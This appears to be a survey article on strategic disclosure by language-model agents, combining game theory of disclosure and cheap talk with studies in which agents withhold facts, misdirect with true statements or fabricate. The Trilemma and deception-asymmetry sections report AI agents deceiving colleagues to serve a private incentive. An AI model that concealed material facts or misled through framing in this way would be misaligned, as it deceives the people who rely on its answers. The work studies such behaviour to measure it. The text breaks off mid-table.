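# Strategic information disclosure by language-model agents under questioning

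## What a source can do when it is questioned

Strategic information disclosure is choosing which private facts to reveal to someone who wants them. Reporters, doctors, lawyers and police officers encounter it in their work, and economists have modelled it for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to study it with language models, using them to simulate reluctant people or to act on behalf of people whose secrets they hold.

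Suppose a reporter interviews a plant manager after an accident. He knows six facts. Four would not hurt him: a valve burst at 2:40 on a Tuesday morning, two workers went to hospital, the fire brigade arrived within nine minutes, and it was the coldest night of the winter. The other two would: an inspector had told the plant in March to replace that valve and nobody did, and a supervisor had switched off the alarm that night. The reporter has ten questions and wants to learn as many of the facts as she can. The manager is the source and the reporter is the questioner. Each fact is an information item and counts once, when he first reveals it.

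A questioner asks a source, "What went wrong that night?" Three facts answer the question: the burst valve, the inspector's warning and the silent alarm. The source could reply in any of the following ways.

| Form | The manager's reply | Relevant items given |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | "A valve burst at 2:40. An inspector told us in March to replace it and we hadn't. The alarm was off, too." | 3 |
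| Partial disclosure | "A valve burst at 2:40, and I'm sorry to say the alarm was off." | 2 |
| Withholding | "I'm not going to discuss the cause." | 0 |
| Evasive answer | "My thoughts tonight are with the families." | 0 |
| Fabrication | "A valve burst. It had passed every inspection." | 1, plus a falsehood |

In full disclosure the source reveals every relevant fact he holds, and in partial disclosure he reveals some and withholds others. Withholding means leaving out a relevant fact without saying anything false. The manager withholds when he refuses to discuss the cause, and also when he admits to the alarm but doesn't mention the inspector. An evasive answer responds to a question without giving the information requested, and a tired reporter may mistake it for a real one. Fabrication is stating something false. A source can fabricate and disclose in the same answer, as the last row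 shows.

A partial answer can deceive where an open refusal does not. When the manager refuses to discuss the cause, the reporter knows that she lacks something and may guess that it is bad. (Such guesses can lead to what game theorists call unraveling, in which people treat silence as bad news until nearly everyone discloses.) When he mentions the valve and the alarm and then stops, she has no sign that anything is missing. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents under pressure, counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and the reply would leave the user with a false understanding. It does not count open refusal or admitted incompleteness. By that test, the manager's partial reply conceals the inspector's warning, but his refusal to talk is not concealment.

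He can also mislead with true statements alone. If he answers, "It was the coldest night of the winter," he gives her one of his six facts, but it points her to the wrong cause. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call this pragmatic distortion, which means using true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, call nearly the same thing misdirection. In their experiment, personal agents staffed a project for four simulated employees. Two of the employees had privately refused to work with a third, and their agents had to justify their staffing choices in a shared channel. Of the 135 agents that acted on the refusal, 41 made false claims, another 66 misdirected without any specific false claim, and 28 did neither. Only 8 of the 41 false claims were outright inventions. Most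 of the others started from something true, typically real past work, and drew a conclusion that the agent's own information contradicted. A scorer who looked only for false statements would have missed 66 of the 107 agents that misled their colleagues.

Many studies use an older set of terms: falsification (fabrication), concealment (withholding that misleads) and equivocation (vague or noncommittal language, which covers many evasive answers). *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to language models playing *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors try to pass as ordinary crew. The impostors rarely made facts up and instead left things out or stayed vague. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) uses a coarser scale. A judge model sorted each agent's public comments into truthful revelation, withholding and lying. The scale omits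 partial disclosure because each agent had a private signal to either reveal or keep.

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test fabrication, but only 18% test omission and three touch on pragmatic distortion. They attribute the neglect of omission to the practical difficulty of specifying what an answer should have contained. A list of information items removes this difficulty, since anyone who has the manager's six facts can check which ones the reporter missed. But the list counts every item equally, so a reporter who gets only the four harmless facts scores four out of six despite missing the two that matter.

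### Who persuades whom

The word "persuasion" has two meanings in this literature. In one, the reporter may persuade the manager to open up. She says that she will be fair to him, acknowledges that he has had a terrible week, and saves the hard question for the end. If this works, he feels understood and safe with her, which is called rapport, and he gives her more items of information. Simulators of this kind usually keep a score, called the persuasion level, of how far the questioner has won the source over.

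The manager may also persuade the reporter. He tells her about the cold night, the burst valve and the fire brigade's quick response, and she concludes that the plant had bad luck. His success depends on what she believes afterwards, and the number of facts he gives her is a poor measure of it. *Verification Required* (2026) models this kind of persuasion as a game between two language models, with a sender in the manager's role and a receiver in the reporter's. The sender has private information and gains by moving the receiver's prediction, but its score drops for each claim it states outright and when the receiver catches it in a lie. The receiver can check some of the claims with tools, but using them lowers its own score.

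The reporter and the manager can influence each other in the same interview. Her kindness may lead the manager to tell her about the alarm, while the manager's choice of words leaves her thinking that the switch failed by itself. A simulator that only counts the items disclosed would score that interview as a success for her.

### What the model can see

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a given text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. A source agent, meaning a source played by a language model, can be simpler than that. In the simplest design, it reads the question and replies.

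The context is the text available to the model as it writes, including the conversation so far and anything the surrounding software adds. It normally begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes before the conversation starts. The plant manager's system prompt might read, "You manage a chemical plant. There has been an accident. Here are six facts. Do not volunteer the last two." The questioner does not usually see the system prompt.

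In this set-up the secret is text in the model's context, a few lines above the reporter's question, and only the model's handling of its instructions keeps it out of the reply. A designer who wants the inspector's warning to stay hidden can put it in the context and tell the model to keep it secret, or she can leave it out until some condition holds. If she leaves it out, the model cannot reveal it early except by a lucky guess.

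Builders of simulated clients and patients have tended to keep undisclosed information out of the model's context. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) found it hard to control what came out at each turn when the model had the client's full profile from the start, so its software adds at most one new item per turn. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) compares the two approaches directly. One virtual patient had all its sensitive topics in the context, along with an instruction to begin guarded and open up as trust grew. The other ran on the same model (gpt-4o-mini) but received sensitive topics only after the trainee had earned them. The first patient disclosed sensitive material in 42% of turns, against 15% for the second. The paper calls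 this initial evidence, because the first patient answered recorded trainee questions and no trainee could react to what it said.

Agents can follow an instruction to keep a secret, though. Taraz and colleagues varied one part of the system prompt across seven open-weight models, with 140 agents at each setting. When the prompt did not mention confidentiality, 71% of agents disclosed their employee's refusal to work with the colleague. An instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 1%. The agents could read the secret in every setting. Even under the strongest wording, 16% of agents disclosed a second private fact from the same message thread, that the employee was unprepared for the task she wanted. These agents treated it as information about their own employee that was fine to share. Models may follow a flat prohibition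 more easily than an instruction to open up at the right moment, but this is a guess, because the two experiments differ in model, task and scoring.

### Three ways to arrange the choice

Who or what picks the facts matters most when reading any of these experiments. Three arrangements are common, and papers can use the same vocabulary for different ones.

**A programmed rule chooses the facts.** A disclosure gate, which is a rule outside the text generator, determines which facts the source may reveal at each turn, and the model only words them. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026), the patient's trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays the same when she is neutral and falls when she is dismissive. The model receives a hidden fact only after the clinician has met that fact's opening condition and trust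 has reached its threshold. *NewsInterview* (Spangher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser gate, a random draw that tends to release more items as the persuasion level rises. If a reporter gets more facts from such a source by being kind, that is because the designer wrote the rule that way. We can still use the simulator to learn about the reporter, for instance whether she notices that she has to be kind.

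**The model plays a role.** The system prompt describes a nervous manager who fears for his job and warms to people who listen, and the model works out what he would say. Its portrayal may be poor. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) compares what models said about how people behave in the Trust Game, a standard experiment on trusting a stranger with money, with how the same models behaved when they played those people, and finds systematic inconsistencies. The models were from the older Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, and newer ones may do better. Still, asking a model how the manager would respond to sympathy is no substitute for observing how it responds when it plays him.

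**The model pursues a payoff and chooses what to disclose.** It learns that the manager keeps his job if the story blames the weather and loses it if the reporter catches him lying, and nobody tells it to be nervous or guarded. The sender in *Verification Required* is in this position. The agents in *Trilemma* are in nearly the same position, but without a formal payoff. They had an ordinary instruction to handle the staffing, found the private refusal in old messages, and could disclose it, withhold it, deceive their colleagues or give up the task their employee wanted.

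Only the third arrangement directly shows what a model does when the choice is its own, and even there an omission may not be strategic. A model may leave out the alarm simply because it wrote a short answer. Shi and colleagues call a misleading output strategic only if the model has an objective, represents misleading the other party as serving that objective, and selects the output for that reason. One way to look for this is to change the incentive and see whether the withholding changes with it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* reports a roughly similar test. Prompting agents to think strategically had no robust effect on how they communicated, and the experiment could not show whether they were unable or unwilling to carry out a more complex deception.

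How often a model lies when told to, for example while playing a secretive character, looks like a bad estimate of how often it lies when it only has something to gain from secrecy. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two settings in one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using some prompts that told it to deceive and others that only gave it a reason to. When told to deceive, the model readily made things up and left things out, and a judge model scored its answers at 92.8 out of 100 for fabrication and 80.2 for omission. With only an incentive, it still left things out fairly often (49.7) but rarely made things up (6.2). The model's internal activity in the two settings also overlapped only partly. The directions that separated honest from deceptive answers had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical and chance was about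 0.01. Classifiers trained on instructed deception could tell honest from deceptive answers in the incentive setting (89% balanced accuracy), but they could not tell fabrication from omission there. The study covers one model, with scenarios that another model wrote, and it would be good to see it repeated.

Results do not carry over reliably even between two tasks within the third arrangement. Taraz and colleagues ran a variant in which the agent could accept a movable appointment and then cite it as a fixed obstacle. In the main task, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, but the model used the appointment excuse in 8 of 10 runs of the variant. Every Kimi K3 agent misled in the main task, but the model seldom used the excuse in the variant. The variant also had the stricter confidentiality wording, which may explain part of the change for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taraz and colleagues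 do not claim that their rates transfer to other settings.

There are four kinds of evidence. Theory predicts what a rational source would reveal, given its payoffs and the questioner's ability to check its answers. Studies of people measure whether rapport makes human sources tell more and whether listeners notice when they dodge a question. Simulators use a language model as the source, usually instructed to follow a rule or play a role, to train or test questioners. In controlled games, the model has something to gain and decides for itself what to reveal.

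## Game theory of facts that can be checked

The simplest formal results on disclosure concern a source who can hide facts but cannot lie without being caught. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both studied a seller who knows the quality of his product and a buyer who doesn't. They concluded that the seller will tell the buyer everything, even when the product is poor, if she can check whatever he says and thinks carefully about whatever he leaves out.

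### How silence unravels

Suppose quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The seller can prove the number to the buyer or say nothing, and the buyer pays the quality she expects. If every seller stayed silent, she would learn nothing from silence and would pay the average, 3. But then a seller with a 5 could get 5 by proving it, and a seller with a 4 could get 4. Once those two prove their numbers, only 1, 2 and 3 remain among the silent, and a buyer who realises this pays 2 for silence. A seller with a 3 then gains by proving it, and the price for silence falls again.

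| Qualities still silent | What the buyer pays for silence | Who does better by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

This process is called unraveling. The rows are steps in the buyer's reasoning, and the buyer can work through all of them before the seller speaks. In any silent group of mixed quality, the best seller is worth more than the group's average and would rather speak. The process stops only when the lowest-quality seller is the only one still silent. He gets 1 whether he speaks or not, and the buyer knows exactly what he has.

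Grossman lets the seller be vague as well as silent. In his example, a seller has boxes that could each hold 0 to 100 apples, and may put any true label on a box. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer should therefore read a partial disclosure as meaning the lowest quality consistent with it. By the same reasoning, a reporter told by the plant manager that "there was some trouble with the equipment" should assume the worst trouble those words allow.

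Grossman wanted to know whether a law that makes sellers disclose would add anything to a law against lying. In this setting it would not. He deliberately picked a case that looks bad for the buyer, a monopolist who will never deal with her again, so neither competition nor reputation can explain the result. It comes entirely from what she infers, and it needs all of the following:

- The buyer can check every claim for free, so the seller does not lie.
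- The seller knows the quality and can prove it, and the buyer knows that he can.
- Proving it costs him nothing.
- He wants a high price, and she knows that he does.
- She reads silence as the worst, and he expects her to.

Few interviews meet all five conditions, and some failures matter much more than others.

### A source who may have nothing to tell

In Milgrom's version of the second condition, the buyer must be able to detect that the seller is withholding something. Often she can't, because he may never have had the product tested. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) traces this case to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, in which a source who has evidence can either disclose it or pretend to have none, and a source without evidence can't prove that he has none.

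To see how much cover this gives, let quality be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and let p be the chance that the seller has no proof. Sellers with proof will show it if their quality is above some threshold t and hide it otherwise. So two kinds of seller are silent. Those without proof make up a share p of all sellers and have an average quality of ½. Those who are hiding something make up a share (1 − p)t and have an average quality of t/2. The buyer pays the average over both groups:

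price of silence = [p × ½ + (1 − p)t × t/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t]

A seller exactly at the threshold must get the same price either way, so the price of silence must equal t. Multiplying out gives (1 − p)t² + 2pt − p = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √p / (1 + √p).

If p is ¼, then √p is ½ and the threshold is ⅓. A quarter of all sellers have no proof, and their average quality is ½. A third of the remaining three quarters hide their proof. They are also a quarter of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/6. Because the two groups are the same size, the buyer pays the midpoint of ½ and 1/6, which is ⅓.

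Half of all sellers are silent in this example, and half of the silent ones are honest. Both shares equal √p for any p, so a small doubt has a surprisingly large effect. If only one seller in a hundred lacks proof, the threshold is 1/11, and one seller in ten is silent. Nine out of ten silent sellers are then hiding something, and they can do it because buyers can't tell them from the one who has no proof. The plant manager benefits in the same way from managers who really didn't hear about the inspection.

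In Jiang's own model, the receivers are investors who can never be sure they have seen a hedge fund's full record. The fund trades with its own money before it opens to them, and they don't know when this trial period began. The manager can leave out any number of early weeks but can't cut weeks from the middle. Jiang shows that some managers include weak early weeks instead of starting the record where it looks best. If every manager with a bad record showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that a manager whose record was only slightly bad would rather show it. When two starting points look equally good, the manager discloses at least as far back as the earlier one, because a manager with a shorter history could not copy her. Investors therefore have some reason to trust a long record over a short one that looks just as good, and the same might be true in interviews.

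### Costs of telling, and unclear motives

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model keeps the informed seller, but disclosing proof lowers his payoff by c, whatever the proof shows. For the plant manager, c might be the trouble he gets into for talking to a reporter at all, even if he has only good things to say. With quality again uniform from 0 to 1, sellers below a threshold t stay silent, and the buyer pays them their average quality, t/2. A seller at the threshold is indifferent between that and the t − c he would get by disclosing, so t = 2c.

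With a cost of 0.1, for example, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent and get 0.1 each. A seller at 0.2 who speaks also gets 0.1 after paying the cost. Once the cost reaches ½, nobody speaks, because even a seller with a perfect product would get at most ½ after paying it, and silence already brings ½. Every silent seller has proof of his quality, but the buyer can conclude from his silence only that his quality is below 2c, not that it is the lowest possible.

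Unraveling also fails if the buyer doesn't know whether the source wants her estimate to be high or low. If half of the owners in the five-level example want to sell and hope for a high valuation, while the other half pay tax on the valuation and hope for a low one, the sellers hide a 1 or a 2 and the taxpayers hide a 4 or a 5. The average quality among silent owners is then 3, and nobody has a reason to change what he does. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 still disclose it, but this doesn't lower the value of silence, because taxpayers with a 4 or a 5 stay silent. A reporter is in the same position when she can't tell whether the manager is protecting himself or trying to get his supervisor fired.

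### A questioner who can check only one fact

The models so far let the receiver check everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, a worker tells an employer how well he did in his last two jobs, and she has time to interview only one of his former bosses. He wants to be hired whatever the truth is, and she can't punish him for lying.

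Suppose a job candidate's performance in each of two past jobs is scored from 0 to 1, with all combinations equally likely. An employer wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 1, but she can check only one score, by calling that job's boss. If she ignores what he says, the best she can do is ask about the first job and hire him if the score is at least ½, which leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If she lets him choose which boss she calls and hires him only if that score is at least ⅔, she is wrong a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better.

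If she let him choose the boss but kept the bar at ½, she would again be wrong a quarter of the time, because he would always send her to the boss who liked him better. With the bar at ⅔, she makes three kinds of mistake, each with probability 1/18: turning down a worker who did fairly well in both jobs, hiring one who was excellent in the first job and terrible in the second, and hiring one who was terrible in the first and excellent in the second.

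Some error is unavoidable, for a reason that Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Suppose each of a worker's two jobs went either well or badly, and the employer wants only workers who did well in both. A worker who did well only in the first job can say whatever a qualified worker would say, and he passes if she checks that job. Likewise, a worker who did well only in the second job passes if she checks that one. So if she never turns down a qualified worker, these two workers' chances of being hired must add up to at least 1. She can shift errors from one type of worker to another but can't eliminate them. With two facts, though, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time.

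Letting the source pick the fact works when a high value on one fact can make up for a low value on the other. It works less well when the question is whether two facts are consistent with each other. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that the two witnesses against his client contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Either testimony is useless on its own. The judge's best rule is to have the lawyer describe both testimonies, toss a coin to pick a witness, and accept the claim if that witness's testimony matches the description. If each witness has four possible testimonies and all combinations are equally likely, this rule is wrong in 1/8 of cases, compared with 3/16 for the best rule without a coin.

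This gives fairly concrete advice to a reporter with time for one phone call before her deadline. If she wants to know whether the plant was well run overall, she should ask the manager for his best piece of evidence and set a high standard for it. If she doubts that his story is consistent, she should hear all of it first and then check a detail that he couldn't have predicted. She doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein show that, given how the speaker behaves, following it is in the listener's interest once she has heard him.

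In *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024), a firm asks a worker to choose the track on which it will evaluate him. One track suits people with stronger technical skills, and the firm earns more by using his choice. *Selected Facts* finds that a sender who chooses which fact to reveal will not always reveal the strongest one in her favour. A receiver who sees a middling fact therefore can't conclude that all the facts she withheld are weaker.

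### How people play the game

The theory depends on the receiver drawing the right conclusion from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game to test whether people do. A sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then acted on what she had learned. The researchers also asked participants in both roles what they believed.

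Unraveling was incomplete, as senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

The senders' silence thus looks like a sensible response to trusting receivers, and the five-level game illustrates why. Suppose that buyers pay 2.5 when a seller stays silent, though they should pay 1. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 still disclose, but a seller with a 2 now earns more by staying silent, as the seller with a 1 does. The silent sellers' products are worth 1.5 on average, so buyers overpay for them by an average of 1. The seller with a 2 has no reason to disclose unless buyers become more sceptical.

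Senders' beliefs were correlated with their silence, but this does not prove that changing what a sender expects would make him talk. The receivers who did badly also lacked the repeated feedback that would have shown them their mistakes, so their results may not fully apply to experienced reporters and detectives, who do get some. However, a reporter who never finds out about the inspector's warning gets no feedback about that interview.

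### Facing a silent source

Silence is strong evidence only if the source could easily have spoken. A questioner can strengthen this evidence before she asks. If the reporter first gets the manager to confirm that he receives all inspection reports, he can no longer plausibly be ignorant of the March report. In Dye's model, lowering the chance of real ignorance from ¼ to 1/100 cuts the inferred value of a silent source's information from ⅓ to 1/11. She can also reduce the harm he would suffer from talking, for instance by promising not to name him. In Verrecchia's model, cutting this harm, called the disclosure cost, from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the share of silent sources from 40% to 10%.

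She might also tell him how she will read his silence: "If you won't show me the log, I'll assume the valve failed inspection." Unraveling needs this scepticism, and he can respond to it only if he knows about it. But she can be too sceptical, because a source who expects the questioner to hold every admission against him has no reason to make one. Jiang points out that his hedge-fund game also has an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by deviating alone) in which the manager never discloses anything, because the investor would take any disclosed return as a sign that the manager was hiding worse ones.

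Rapport has no obvious place in these models, because the seller cares only about the price and any cost of speaking, not whether the buyer is kind. If people do tell more to someone they trust, the natural way to model this is to assume that rapport lowers the cost of speaking. Rapport might also change what the source wants, in which case the models would need different payoffs.

The models also assume that the buyer knows what the seller could have told her, so she always notices an omission. In a real conversation, the listener may not. The manager's partial answer about the valve and the alarm, for example, gives the reporter no sign that anything is missing. Detailed questions help here, apart from any pressure they add, because once she asks "Did anyone inspect that valve this year?", she can notice if the manager doesn't answer.

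Counting disclosed information items also differs from measuring what the questioner learns, as these models do. In the five-level game, the seller with a 1 may say nothing and the buyer still learns exactly what he has, but a count of disclosed items would give her a score of zero. The count therefore understates what a good questioner finds out. A reporter may still be right to care about it, since she can't publish her inference from a refusal as if the manager had admitted it.

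A source agent may stay silent because of its system prompt. If the prompt forbids the simulated manager to discuss the cause, whatever it was, and the agent obeys, it refuses equally often whether the cause is embarrassing or innocent. A questioner who knows about the rule should learn nothing about the cause from a refusal, but one who doesn't will probably conclude that the plant was at fault. In *Verification Required*, the agents choose for themselves what to disclose, but disclosing and checking both lower their payoffs, so an omission need not be a sign of bad news.

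Finally, some claims take the reporter effort or money to check. Grossman offers a partial substitute for cases where quality is too hard to verify but some later event is easy to see. Nobody can easily inspect how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. If buyers dislike risk, they will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the seller is trying to mislead them. The manager can offer little of that kind. He could promise to resign if the alarm records contradict him, but if nobody can ever get the records, he can make that promise and lie without consequence.

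## Game theory of claims that cannot be checked

If nobody can ever get the alarm records, the manager can tell the reporter anything about the alarm without penalty. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Unraveling fails here because a manager with something to hide can make the same claims as one with nothing to hide. If every manager wants the reporter to think as well of the plant as possible, they will all make whichever claim impresses her most, and she will learn nothing from it.

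Cheap talk can carry information only if the sender does not want to push the receiver's belief as far as it will go. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender whose interests partly agree with the receiver's and who reports only a range that contains the truth.

### Why answers become vague

Let the quality of the plant's maintenance be a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The manager knows this number, but the reporter doesn't, and she has to choose a rating for her story. She wants the rating to equal the truth, and her loss is the square of the gap between them. He wants the rating to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount b, called his bias, and his loss is the square of the gap between the rating and that target. He wants to look somewhat better than he deserves, but not so much better that his own workers would find the story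 ridiculous.

Take b = 0.1. If the reporter believed any number he named, a manager at 0.5 would say 0.6. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would then add 0.2, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But two vague statements, "poor" and "good", can survive. Say that managers below some cut-off t call the maintenance poor and the rest call it good. The reporter then gives the average quality of each group, t/2 or (1 + t)/2. A manager exactly at t must not care which word he uses, so his target, t + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two ratings:

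t + 0.1 = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 0.3.

The two ratings are therefore 0.15 and 0.65. A manager at 0.29 wants 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15, so he admits that the maintenance was poor. A manager at 0.31 wants 0.41, which is slightly closer to 0.65, so he says that it was good.

The same reasoning works for any number of statements. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) gives the general step: a sender on the boundary between two neighbouring intervals is indifferent only if the upper interval is longer than the lower one by 4b. If the lowest interval has length ℓ, the next ones have lengths ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on. N intervals have to fill the line from 0 to 1, so

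Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the manager can convey at most two. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so he conveys nothing when b is ¼ or more.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cut-offs | Share of the reporter's expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
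| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The intervals get longer towards the top because the manager is tempted to overstate how well the plant is maintained. The reporter can believe a fairly precise admission of bad maintenance, since it goes against the manager's interest, but can believe his praise for the plant only if it is vague.

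These are upper limits. The reporter may also ignore everything the speaker says, which leaves the speaker no reason to say anything meaningful. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that interval equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

The manager is vague because the reporter wouldn't believe anything more precise, even though vagueness hurts him too. *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (2019) shows that his expected loss is always hers plus b², however many intervals they use, so both prefer more detail. At b = 0.1, her loss is about 0.031 and his is about 0.041. If he could make her believe the exact truth, hers would fall to zero and his to 0.01.

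### Choosing the rule before learning the facts

The manager lacks commitment. A sender has commitment if he chooses a rule linking facts to messages before he learns the facts, the receiver knows the rule, and he follows it whatever the facts are. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) shows that a sender with commitment tells the truth in the game above. In other games he does better by telling only part of the truth.

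*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, and the law requires him to report all the results.

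With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. Since half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, she convicts all 60.

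The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that most defendants are innocent, and convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence in front of her. No investigation could get him more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70 cases correctly, as she would have by acquitting everyone.

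This result depends on the prosecutor being unable to change the report afterwards. If he could, he would call every defendant incriminated, the judge would ignore him, and he would win no convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where such commitment is plausible. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, schools choose grading policies before they see students' work, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that no other form of communication between the two parties can benefit the sender more, so their result is an upper limit on what he can achieve without commitment.

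Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a country's leader sometimes dictates the central bank's report, and readers can't tell when. Suppose the prosecutor's report is honest with probability c and otherwise always incriminates. If c is 80%, he can compensate with a more accurate investigation that incriminates only 2 in 7 innocent defendants, and the judge still convicts 60% of all defendants. This works as long as c is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, even a perfect investigation leaves the judge less than half sure of guilt after an incriminating report, and convictions drop to zero.

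### Whether a conversational agent can commit

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model advisers can't commit to a fixed policy, because they speak after seeing the relevant input and nobody outside can verify that they follow one. The language models in the study revealed far more than Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts.

A language model's replies do formally follow a rule of the same kind as the prosecutor's. The developer fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its system prompt before the conversation, and together these determine how likely each reply is for each set of facts. But the reporter doesn't know the rule, and the developer can rewrite it overnight. The rule might also amount to "look at the facts, then say whatever helps", which is cheap talk again.

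It seems wrong to treat an agent as committed to a disclosure scheme merely because an experiment borrows a theory that assumes commitment. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender first publicly commits to a scheme for choosing its signals. But in their training set-up, the sender model receives the true state and the payoffs and then writes its message, without announcing a scheme or being held to one. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, separate commitment from framing. A solver computes how signals depend on the facts, the sender commits to that scheme, and the language model searches for a persuasive framing that doesn't depend on the facts.

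A simulated source with a disclosure gate could have full commitment if its designer published the gate's rule. The commitment would belong to the designer, and the model would only supply the words. Without a published rule, the questioner could test the same agent on many invented cases and count how often it conceals a bad inspection. This would give her a rate like the prosecutor's 3 in 7, and she would be unsure only whether she is now talking to the agent she tested.

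### Talking for longer

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) shows that a conversation with many turns, such as an interview, can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has private information. This holds although the messages cannot be verified and do not directly affect either side's payoff. The source can reveal part of what he knows, and what happens next can depend on chance.

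Two parties who can only talk to each other usually simulate a fair coin flip with a jointly controlled lottery. Each picks A or B at random, and they announce their choices at the same moment. If the letters match, the result is heads, and otherwise it is tails. Neither party can shift the odds alone, so both can trust the result.

Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, apply this to Crawford and Sobel's game, building on a 2004 result by Krishna and Morgan. With a single message, communication breaks down when the bias b reaches ¼. With a second round, it remains possible up to b = 1/√8, about 0.35. The manager first says whether the maintenance was middling or extreme. If it was middling, the talk ends. If it was extreme, a lottery decides whether the talk ends or he goes on to say which extreme.

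In one solution for b = 0.3, the manager says "middling" if his plant is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.96 and "extreme" otherwise, and the talk ends after "extreme" 86% of the time. "Middling" gets him a safe rating of about 0.50, while "extreme" usually gets him 0.46 and occasionally 0.03 or 0.98. A manager with a nearly perfect plant gambles on "extreme" for the chance of 0.98. A manager at 0.02 also gambles, because he wants only 0.32 and the safe rating is too high for him. Managers in the middle prefer the safe rating. The gain is small, since this solution removes less than 4% of the reporter's expected loss, but a single message would remove none. Chen and colleagues also find that for biases between ⅛ and 1/√8, further rounds keep improving the best result within the class of conversations they study.

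Repeated dealings help much more. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) models two parties who interact repeatedly and care about the future. In the best outcomes, the source tells the whole truth and the receiver moves her decision towards what he wants, but always less than halfway. Either can punish the other by going back to worse communication. However large his bias, her average loss can stay below about 0.017, compared with 0.083 when she learns nothing. A reporter who covers the same plant for years could learn a lot from its manager in exchange for slightly kinder stories.

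### Holding back the proof

Sometimes the source can prove what he says and choose when to prove it. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) gives an example in which an expert knows which of two equally likely states, K or L, is true, and a decision-maker picks one of five actions based on how likely she thinks K is.

| Action | She chooses it when her belief in K is | Expert's payoff in K | Expert's payoff in L |
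|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 20% | 5 | 1 |
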